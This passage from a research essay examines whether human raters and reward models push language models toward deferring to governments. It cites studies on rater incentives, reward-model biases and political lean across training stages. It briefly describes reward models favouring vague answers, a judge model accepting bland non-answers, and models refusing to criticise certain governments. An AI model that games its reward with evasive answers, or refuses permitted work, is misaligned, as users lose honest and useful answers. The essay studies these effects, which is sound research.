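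But OpenAI also told these raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when rating training data, which should have discouraged evasive answers. It also hired a second group without the screening test. The unscreened raters had similar preferences to the screened raters and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If screening had selected for shared caution, the screened raters should have agreed more often. However, the comparison covers all kinds of prompts, and only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content.

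More recent evidence comes from GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a report of 11 September 2025 by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former employees. One said that GlobalLogic gave the same case to several raters and held "consensus meetings" when their ratings differed. In practice, she said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers.

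Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more specialised ones. Layoffs during 2025 had reduced the workforce to about 1,500, and AFP reports that almost 250 people lost their GlobalLogic jobs in September, after several had complained about pay. People in this position have good reason not to stand out, but nobody in the Guardian report describes losing work over an unusual rating or favouring a government's account to avoid trouble. By April 2025 the guidelines had also become less strict in at least one respect, requiring raters to accept answers that repeated a slur the user had typed. Google says these ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact" its models.

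The time limits could also lead to deference. One rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of around 500 words fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In December 2024 Google also told contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. A rater with 15 minutes and no knowledge of Iran can confirm that a death toll matches a government web page, but can't find out whether the page is right. If she then prefers the official figure, she is taking a shortcut, and she might do so even if nobody checked her work.

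Some workers come to share the views of the people who check them. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. Workers took their doubts to a team leader, then to quality control, then to the client. One potential client let a team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, but the team still tried to guess what the client would value most. A reviewer named Elisabeth recalled being certain of her reading of some instructions until the client said it was wrong, and then deciding that she had been wrong all along.

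Elisabeth had changed her opinion, not hidden it to keep her job, so paying her to be honest would not have brought the old one back. The fieldwork concerns image labelling and deference to paying clients, so we can learn little from it about how people rate answers on politics. A government's view would reach such workers mainly through the client, such as in the wording of rating guidelines.

### Experiments on pay and agreement

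The closest test of strategic rating comes from research on "peer prediction", a method that pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tried this in an online game that the same players repeated many times. The payments were meant to reward honesty, but players learned to collect them by all reporting the same thing, whatever they had seen. Without peer prediction, most players told the truth. This is good evidence that people will coordinate for money, though repeated play made it easier. Chatbot raters often work alone and may never learn what others chose.

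Checks can also improve ratings. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, asked online workers to analyse content under different incentive schemes. Their slides, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, list 14 conditions, including a plain appeal to do the right thing, a bonus for agreeing with others and a fine for disagreeing. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the fine was one of the two most effective schemes, while social appeals had no measurable effect.

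That task had right answers, and strangers usually find the right answer easiest to agree on, so fining them for disagreeing gives them a reason to look harder. A disputed death toll also has a right answer, but raters can't find it in 15 minutes. They would have to agree on something else, and the official figure is an obvious candidate because everybody can look it up.

The other leading scheme was the "Bayesian truth serum", which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed to remove the advantage of siding with the majority. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The main part of the score is:

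score for an answer = ln(actual share who chose it / predicted share)

Suppose all raters predict that 30% of them will choose the bolder answer about the police shooting, but 45% do. The bolder answer then scores ln(0.45/0.30), or +0.41, while the cautious answer scores ln(0.55/0.70), or −0.24. A rater with a minority view can therefore expect to score best by reporting it. It is less certain that this works on real people. Lehmann (2024) reviews such schemes, calls for more experiments and notes that most are too complex to explain easily to participants.

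Strong pressure to conform should also produce high agreement. If a share p of raters picks one answer, two raters chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50.5% for a 55–45 split and 82% for a 90–10 split. But raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. These raters were evidently not all giving the answer they expected from everyone else, though they could still have done so on the small number of prompts about governments.

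### What people prefer when they rate freely

The police shooting example assumed that a small majority prefers the cautious answer. But most of the evidence suggests that people dislike caution, at least when it makes an answer less useful.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Participants wrote their own prompts, so there was no reference answer to match. Refusals significantly lowered an answer's score, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by less. Together with length and formatting, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

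PRISM also shows that other people's choices on contested subjects would be hard to guess. Participants who asked similar questions, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers. Even the model most popular with a representative American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four or fewer models they saw. A rater who wanted to play safe would probably find the company's reference answer easier to guess than another rater's opinion.

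Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested caution more directly by instructing models to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively. They hid these instructions from the raters, who gave the cautious answers the worst ratings. Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68, although this may be because good answers sound more assertive. In a separate experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did.

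These raters had something to lose, since Hosking and colleagues recruited only people with a 100% approval record on earlier tasks, but they still rated cautious answers lower. However, the tasks in this study were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a confident answer is unlikely to get anyone into trouble.

The study also suggests how raters could come to favour officials without respecting or fearing them. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in less assertive ones, judging by the researchers' own careful checks. Governments tend to sound sure of themselves. The official "The death toll was 3,117" is more assertive than the activists' "at least 6,126 people died, and the true number may be higher", so a rater who likes confident answers may prefer the official figure. That preference would disappear if the activists' count sounded equally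 sure.

If people liked official sources for their own sake, they should prefer answers that cite them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and chose between answers from two models with web search. They then extended the Bradley-Terry rule to estimate how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning. Answers that cited technology sites (coefficient 0.073), blogs and forums (0.061) or social media (0.057) tended to win more votes, and those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071) tended to win fewer. These effects are tiny. If two answers differ only in how often they cite technology sites, and by a typical amount, the one that cites them more has about a 52% chance of winning instead of 50%.

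Miroyan and colleagues put government, military and university sites in a single category, and they don't single it out as helping or hurting an answer. Even a clear result for that category wouldn't show whether users were responding to ministries or universities. The votes also show only correlations. Answers that cite Wikipedia, for instance, may do badly because people often ask about recent events. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which analyses the same votes, found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news outlets made a significant difference to users' choices.

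Search Arena voters seem to pay limited attention to what citations contain. Irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly (0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). An answer full of links to ministry websites might therefore do well because of the number of links. These voters had no job to protect, so their votes are weak evidence of what a paid rater would do under pressure.

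### Caution and respect for officials

Fear of causing harm and respect for officials can lead a rater to the same choice or to opposite ones. A health agency's vaccine schedule is both official and safe to repeat. But in 2021 Tanzania's health minister recommended a vegetable smoothie against Covid-19, and a rater worried about harm should mark down an answer that passes on this advice. The two motives would probably work out like this for a rater in the United States:

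| What the answer does | Rater who fears causing harm | Rater who respects officials |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a health agency's vaccine schedule | Favours it | Favours it |
| Recommends the minister's smoothie | Marks it down | Favours it |
| Gives only Iran's official death toll | Probably marks it down | Favours it |
| Urges people to march against the president | Marks it down | Marks it down |
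| Urges people to march for the president | Marks it down | Favours it |

Raters who want to protect their jobs have to consider what their employer fears. Beijing's account of a protest is the safe choice for a chatbot built in China, where the law holds companies responsible for their models' output. An American company might see the same answer as propaganda. Self-protection can therefore lead raters to favour one government's account and treat another's with suspicion, even if they have no particular respect for any government.

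Nobody seems to have tested whether official backing alone makes raters prefer a claim, with or without checks on their work. The experiments above varied pay or tone, and Search Arena looked at the type of site cited. None of them varied whether a claim came from an official body while keeping its accuracy the same.

An experiment that did so would need pairs of answers that make conflicting claims about an event. Half the raters would see the first claim credited to a ministry, and the other half would see it credited to a research institute with the same record of accuracy. Half of each group would get a flat fee. The rest would lose part of their pay whenever they disagreed with another rater. The quantity of interest is:

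effect of self-protection = (effect of the ministry label with checks) − (effect of the ministry label without checks)

Suppose the label raised the share of raters choosing that answer from 50% to 55% without checks and from 50% to 70% with them. Self-protection would then account for 15 points of the 20-point rise with checks, and the raters' own trust in the ministry for the other 5. The researchers would need about 350 independent ratings in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect. At 15 minutes per rating and $16 an hour, wages would total around $5,600. Detecting a 5-point effect would take nine times as many ratings.

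As in the test of guideline wording, the researchers should include some official claims that turned out to be false. Others should be risky to repeat, like the one about the smoothie, so that the researchers don't mistake caution for deference. They should also ask raters afterwards, with no money at stake, which claim they believe and which they expected others to choose. A rater who believes the institute but picks the ministry's answer is protecting herself. Changing how the company checks her work might help in that case, but it would do little if she picked the ministry's answer because she believed it.

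## Do reward models mark down answers that take a side?

Anthropic openly rewards its models for not taking sides on contested political questions. An ordinary reward model may learn a similar rule from raters' choices, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. If raters prefer balanced answers about politics to answers that argue for a side, the reward model could learn to recognise advocacy by surface signs, such as "should", "must" and calls to action. It would then give a low score to any answer with those signs, including one that urges people to oppose a government policy.

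A penalty for taking a side would apply equally to an answer that urges people to support the policy. It could still favour officials, because a model can state an existing policy without arguing for it. For example, if a country has raised its retirement age from 65 to 67, a model can state as fact that the retirement age is 67, but saying that it should go back to 65 is a demand.

### How an equal penalty could have unequal effects

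Suppose half of a model's answers about pensions convey the government's position and half convey the opposing one. Of the answers conveying the government's position, 20% argue for it, compared with 80% of those conveying the opposing position. The remaining answers on both sides only describe the position. The reward model takes one point off every answer that argues, whichever side it is on.

With β = 1, losing a point multiplies an answer's weight by about 0.37. The penalty is the same for both sides, but 20% of the answers on the government's side lose a point, compared with 80% on the opposing side. The government's side has a weight of 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37), or 0.437, and the opposing side has 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37), or 0.248. The government's share of the answers therefore rises from 50% to 64%.

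The 80–20 split is invented, and the result depends on it. A model can also describe the critics' view without demanding anything, for example by writing that unions want the retirement age back at 65. In the invented case, such descriptions grow from 20% to 40% of the answers on the opposing side. The model still presents the critics' case, but more often attributes it to them, while it states the policy without attribution.

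A penalty on advocacy would help the government mainly when officials are defending a policy already in force. Before the reform passed, the government was the side saying "should", while its opponents could describe the law as it stood, so the penalty would have worked against the government. Even when the penalty helps the government, the result isn't deference as defined here, because the reward model responds to wording, not to who holds the position.

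In disputes about facts, the government may have no advantage when an answer only states a figure, because "3,117 people died" and "at least 6,126 people died" are equally plain statements. The penalty for taking a side matters once the answer adds that the official count is too low. That may be the most useful sentence in the answer, but it can read as an accusation.

### Do people prefer balanced answers?

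Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive policy issues, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from real Reddit posts. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from both. Participants gave their own position on the issue and then rated one answer, without knowing which model had written it. These are the average approval scores, from 0 to 1:

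| Answer | Participants on the conservative side | Participants on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each group gave slightly higher approval to an answer that argued for its own side than to the balanced answer. The balanced answer scored highest only when the two groups were combined. With equal numbers from each group, it averages nearly 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a one-sided answer.

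The first step of the argument therefore depends on who the raters are. On these figures, a one-sided answer scores higher than the balanced one once about 78% of raters agree with it. If nearly all raters support a government's policy, an answer that argues for the policy should score best and one that argues against it should score worst. Raters would then be penalising unpopular views rather than advocacy itself, which would favour officials wherever raters support their policies. This calculation is rough because participants rated single answers, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between two.

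Participants strongly disliked 14% of the one-sided answers and 4% of the balanced ones. This suggests balance is safer for a developer who wants few complaints. But balance has drawbacks on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their side, and some participants complained of false balance. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which more users trusted models' answers after a prompt told the models to be neutral.

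Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues where the answer depends on values, so their results don't show that people want balance when a government disputes a fact that most of the evidence supports.

### What reward models learn from ratings

The second step, in which a reward model turns a mild preference into a rule about surface features, has better support. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four open reward models on five features of writing, including vagueness and jargon. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite 100 answers to increase it, then rewrite those versions to remove it, so that both answers in a pair would show the effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair.

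The reward models picked the vague or jargon-filled version much more often than people did, and their choices on these two features differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Their training data leaned only slightly towards jargon. When just one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry rule. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

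The five features did not include advocacy. Vagueness is the closest, but the researchers tested it only on questions about language-processing research. There, a vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. If the preference for vagueness carries over to politics, it would encourage evasive answers, such as "accounts of the protests differ" in place of a death toll. The preference for jargon could help officials more directly. Government documents often use many technical terms, so an answer written in their style might score well even if it didn't name a source.

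Developers who know to look for these preferences can reduce them. When researchers added training pairs in which the vague, wordy or otherwise biased answer was labelled as worse, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39% to 33%.

Reward models also differ in how highly they score noncommittal answers. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven of them on questions designed to reveal stereotypes, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim had planted a bomb, with "unknown" as one of the options. Two models built on Pythia, a family of open base models, tended to score "unknown" highest, while another, Beaver, never did. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

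### Which opinions score well

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. They used GPT-3.5 to write the pairs, which were matched by topic and similar in length and style. All three models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. This suggests that the models don't penalise all advocacy equally, since both sides should then have scored about the same.

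The lean varied by topic. On climate change, left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 higher than right-leaning ones in the units of the regression, while on taxation right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 higher. So with these reward models, an answer's score could depend on which side it took. But every statement in the test was partisan, and without neutral versions to compare, the results can't show whether taking a side lowers an answer's score.

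Fulay and colleagues sorted statements by party, not by whether a government agreed with them, so their results also can't show whether official backing matters. A left-leaning statement about climate change may match the position of scientific agencies, while a left-leaning call for higher taxes may oppose current law.

Another experiment suggests that reward models can lean left without being trained on political ratings. Fulay and colleagues trained 12 reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of everyday, scientific and encyclopedic facts, after removing the little political content they found. Eleven of the 12 models still favoured left-leaning statements on average. Differences in style between true and false statements could explain this for only one of the four datasets. The lean may have come from pretraining.

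Elle's survey results seem at first to show that reward models prefer moderate answers. Elle turned each reward model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into percentages, then compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Groups with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matches. The best matches were Southerners with less formal education, which we would not expect if the models simply leaned left.

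However, a reward model that favours neither side could produce the same ranking. If it scores "yes" and "no" equally on every question, its percentages are always 50–50. A group that splits 55–45 is then 5 points away, and a group that splits 90–10 is 40 points away. People who share a strong ideology tend to agree with one another, so they would look badly represented even though the model scored their answers no lower than anyone else's.

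Elle also tried telling the reward models which group they should answer on behalf of, and this hardly changed their scores, so developers probably can't fix an unwanted lean just by adding an instruction to the prompt.

Christian and colleagues provide the only result here that concerns authority itself. They had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and ranked every word by its score. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about authority higher than models built on Google's Gemma did. The Llama-based models also ranked those words higher as answers to what the worst thing ever is, so they seem to give authority words higher scores in general rather than to respect authority. Scores for single words also show little about how a model would score a paragraph that criticises a ministry.

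Training experiments by Christian and colleagues suggest that such differences can be hard to remove. They trained reward models on up to about 106,000 comparisons and tracked the gap between Llama and Gemma models in scores for words about achievement and relationships. Closing most of that gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then both still differed from models built on Qwen. Another research team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method meant to preserve more of the base model. Nobody has repeated these experiments with authority words, so a difference in scores for those words might take more or less training to fade.

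### When a model does the judging

A company can penalise advocacy on purpose by having a model judge answers against written principles. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of traits. One trait, in use at some point since early 2024, begins "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". Other traits include not taking sides on subjects such as abortion and immigration, and not pushing people to challenge their views.

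Another trait is for Claude to acknowledge the importance of "traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive viewpoints. Of the published traits, this one comes closest to rewarding deference, but it applies to conversations about social and cultural change and concerns respect for institutions rather than belief in their claims.

A model trained this way can still argue for a side when a user asks it to. Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, most of them about American politics. Each pair had one request from the left and one from the right, and many asked for persuasive essays or arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests and treated the two sides alike in 94% of pairs. Yet in the Oversight Board's study, the same model refused far more requests to criticise restrictive countries than to criticise permissive ones.

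A left–right test would probably miss that gap, because Claude could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still protect the king of Thailand. The test could also miss deference to positions that both American parties share, since there is no left–right pair to compare. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, published ahead of the US midterms, repeats the aim of treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

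Automated judges can also rate evasive answers as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a developer used such a judge to provide rewards, a model could learn to get by with bland non-answers.

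OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 scored answers to about 500 questions and penalised five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. An answer that gives only the government's case for a policy should therefore lose points for selective coverage, and an evasive one for refusing.

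But the rule on selective coverage applies only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist, so the judge has to decide whether the views of a government's critics qualify. The rule against personal opinions exempts views attributed to someone else, as official positions nearly always are. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, where a model might rely on government pages. It presents the scoring system as a way to measure bias and guide improvements, and doesn't say that the scores are used directly as rewards.

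The judge in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) does nearly the opposite. It marks an answer down for heavy hedging that nobody asked for, or for giving a balanced analysis when the user wanted something else. Developers can therefore choose whether to penalise advocacy.

### A reward with visible parts

Most reward models give a single number, so a developer can't see whether an answer lost points for arguing or for something else. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built one that can be taken apart. They had Claude turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 items, each describing one behaviour with a scale for scoring it, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum:

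reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Each s is an answer's score on one item, and each w is that item's weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model read the constitution and rank several answers to each question. They then chose the weights that best explained the rankings. They did this separately for Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

The first version had a single item for political balance. On a single scale, an answer that argues both sides well looks the same as one that argues neither. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that item with two, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. A penalty on advocacy would then appear as a negative weight on both. This penalty would also lower the score of an answer that made both cases well, and so favour one that made neither.

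In one variant, the researchers required weights of at least zero for desirable behaviours and at most zero for undesirable ones. They exempted the two political items, so the rankings determined whether arguing for a side gained or lost points. They have published the fitted weights, so anyone can check the signs.

They had a good reason to add these limits. The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution Gemma was given discourages it. Similarly, a constitution that requires a model to follow the evidence when it contradicts official bodies could still produce a reward that favours those bodies.

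Gaebler and colleagues also deliberately raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones. The models they trained this way became more conservative, even on topics left out of the training, such as abortion and guns. This suggests that a rule about official sources on elections and health, like the one in LaMDA's guidelines, could affect answers on other subjects.

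Another of their experiments suggests a way to limit deference. They altered preference data to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, but those trained with the itemised reward mostly didn't. Its items could capture whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which of them the stereotype favoured. Similarly, a reward with no item for who holds a view would have trouble learning to favour officials' views just because officials hold them. It could still penalise answers for arguing, and so favour existing policy as described above.

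### The missing test

A direct test would need four versions of the same answer. The subject could be the retirement age in an invented country whose government supports 67:

| | Official position | Opposing position |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | The government says that 67 keeps pensions affordable. | Critics say that 67 is too old for manual workers. |
| Advocates | The retirement age should stay at 67, because this keeps pensions affordable. | The retirement age should go back to 65, because 67 is too old for manual workers. |

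Researchers would write many such sets, match the versions for length and give them to several reward models. Two differences matter most:

penalty on advocacy = average score of the two describing answers − average score of the two advocating answers

penalty on dissent = average score of the two official answers − average score of the two opposing answers

These invented scores show what each pattern would look like:

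| What the reward model penalises | Describes official | Describes opposing | Advocates official | Advocates opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dissent | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both, separately | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only advocacy that is also dissent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The pattern isn't always clear from the averages alone. Both penalties in the last row are 0.5, but they would also be 0.5 if the reward model took half a point off for advocacy and another half point off for dissent. The researchers should therefore also check whether advocacy lowers the score more on the opposing side than on the official side.

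In half the sets, the question should say that the government supports a retirement age of 65 instead. Otherwise, a reward model that scores earlier retirement higher whatever the government supports, as the left-leaning ones might, would seem to be responding to the government's position. People should rate the same answers, to show whether the reward model amplifies their preferences or only reproduces them. Because reward models inherit leanings from their base models, the test should include reward models built on several base-model families.

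Adding a fifth version, "the retirement age is 67", would test whether plain statements of policy avoid the penalty. The researchers would also need to count how often models' freely written answers on each side describe and how often they argue, because the rise from 50% to 64% in the earlier example depended on a guess about these frequencies.

The refusal study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to this design, though it tested finished Chinese models rather than reward models. Criticising a government and organising people each made those models refuse more often, which looks like the pattern that two separate penalties would produce.

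Part of the test could use data from Stray and colleagues, who have published their 1,600 answers with people's approval ratings, including answers that argue for each side of 20 policy questions. Researchers could score these answers with open reward models to see whether the models mark down one-sided answers more than people do. They could then label which side matches current policy and check whether the models mark down answers opposing that policy more than answers supporting it.

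## Does the deference come from the training text or from the ratings?

Nobody seems to have measured a model's deference to officials at each stage of its training, but researchers have done this for political opinions. Their results suggest that training text mostly determines which way a model leans, while post-training determines how strongly and consistently it expresses that lean. Deference may not follow the same pattern, because trusting officials is different from leaning left or right.

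### How to separate the stages

The simplest method is to ask a base model and its post-trained versions the same questions. If a preference appears only in the later versions, post-training probably introduced it. But a base model often continues the text instead of answering, so the test can miss a preference it already has.

Researchers can also compare a model's answers on a subject with its training text on the same subject. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases and found no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data. This method requires a publicly available training corpus, and it can show that answers match the text, but not that the text caused them.

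Changing one stage of training and keeping the others fixed gives the best evidence of cause. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the example answers used to train two families of base models, OLMo and T5. The models' cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people, depended mostly on the base model rather than the examples.

### Political opinions in the text and in the model

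The most detailed tracing of political opinions is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose training texts don't overlap. They sampled about 1.4 million English documents from these texts, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

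| Text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents are thus 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling method caught 59% of the left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. A check based on 94 known news outlets adds little, because left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of the political documents but also made up 79% of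 the list.

The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using many different wordings, and turned them into a score from −1 to +1 on each of eight policy issues. They scored the documents on the same issues:

stance of the text = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

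If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the text scores +0.5.

The correlation between the text's scores and the models' scores averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3 it was already 0.92 in the base model, measured against the main pretraining text, then 0.96 after training on example answers and 0.93 after training on preference data. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because Pythia gave so many unusable answers.

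### What eight issues can show

A correlation over eight points is imprecise. Falcon 2's 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98.

The eight points may also amount to little more than one contrast between left and right. Support counts as left-wing on four of the issues and as right-wing on the other four. Suppose the first four average +0.5 and the others −0.5, in both the text and the model's answers, and single issues vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the text's scores were unrelated to the model's within each group, the correlation would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. So a figure of 0.88 shows that the text and the model lean the same way overall, but not that the model took its view of migration from the documents about migration.

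It also doesn't show that a model learned its views from its own corpus. The stances of the four pretraining texts correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon 2's training text almost as well as they match its own. The post-training data leans the same way, so it is hard to tell which stage shaped the finished model.

Finally, a correlation doesn't measure how strong a model's stances are. A base model that scores +0.1 on the first four issues and −0.1 on the others correlates with the text exactly as well as a finished model that scores +0.6 and −0.6. Ceron and colleagues did find weaker stances in base models, and they don't claim to have shown that the text caused any of them.

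### Law and order

The issue closest to authority is law and order, which covers policing, criminal justice, public safety and surveillance. Five of the six datasets show only a weak stance on it, with no significant differences among the five. The models' stances are also weak, except for Pythia's.

The exceptions don't fit the idea that models copy the stance of their training text. OLMo 3's preference data shows a stronger stance on law and order than the pretraining texts do, yet the models trained on it show hardly any. Pythia shows a clearer stance even though its training text doesn't. Measurement error could explain some of this, since Pythia's answers were often unusable and the document labels were least precise on this issue (69% correct, compared with 85% for the environment).

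The issue is how much power the police should have, not whether to believe them. A model's output could favour larger police budgets and still cast doubt on a police account of a shooting.

### Why base models look neutral

Most studies that compare base models with their finished versions attribute the political lean to post-training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with Americans' answers. The base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people, although a tuned model from AI21 Labs still resembled the base models. One OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%.

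Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models scored left of centre, and the base models scored near the centre. Rozado calls the base model result inconclusive because 42% of their responses were invalid and their scores resembled those from random answers. He adds that pretraining could create a political lean that appears only after a model learns to answer questions, even if that later training is politically neutral.

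Post-training could raise a model's measured lean without changing its opinions. For example, if a base model's real lean is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, but 60% of its answers are random, its measured lean is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If post-training only teaches it to answer properly, the measured lean rises to 0.5.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked every question with the options in both orders to check whether base models were choosing by position. They dropped one base model that always chose the first option. The other three gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so they weren't answering at random. These three were mostly near the political centre, while their tuned versions were close to the average strong Democrat. Tuning moved Qwen 2.5 3.4 points to the left on a scale where strong Democrats average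 about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base models expressed a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative opinions, and tuning made their opinions more ideologically consistent.

Other comparisons disagree about the size of the effect. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models close to neutral and a significant shift to the left after tuning. But *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave the models worked examples first, which helps base models to answer. It found that tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions and reversed the lean on a few. The apparent effect of post-training therefore depends partly on how well researchers get the base model to answer.

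These findings conflict less with those of Ceron and colleagues than they seem. If a base model has a weak, inconsistent lean that post-training strengthens, the base model will score near the centre on average, but its positions will still correlate with its training text across issues. Post-training may also hide a lean without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the internals of one base model with those of its tuned version and concludes that post-training leaves partisan structure intact.

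### Changing one stage at a time

Experiments show that both the training text and the ratings can cause a lean. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text. The models generally shifted towards the lean of the new text, but most shifts were small. On a scale from −10 to +10 for social values, news articles moved RoBERTa by 0.64 on average and Reddit posts by 1.60. The largest shift, from 2.97 to −3.03, came from left-leaning Reddit posts. The later experiment with Chinese scripted news also changed a model's answers by changing its training text.

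Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through post-training, repeatedly testing them on 550 questions about values. Training on example answers had the most influence, often very early. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, raised its chance of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, instead raised its chance of supporting immigration by 15 points. The datasets differed in the same way, with 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. A model can therefore learn to avoid taking sides by imitating another model, without any rater asking it to.

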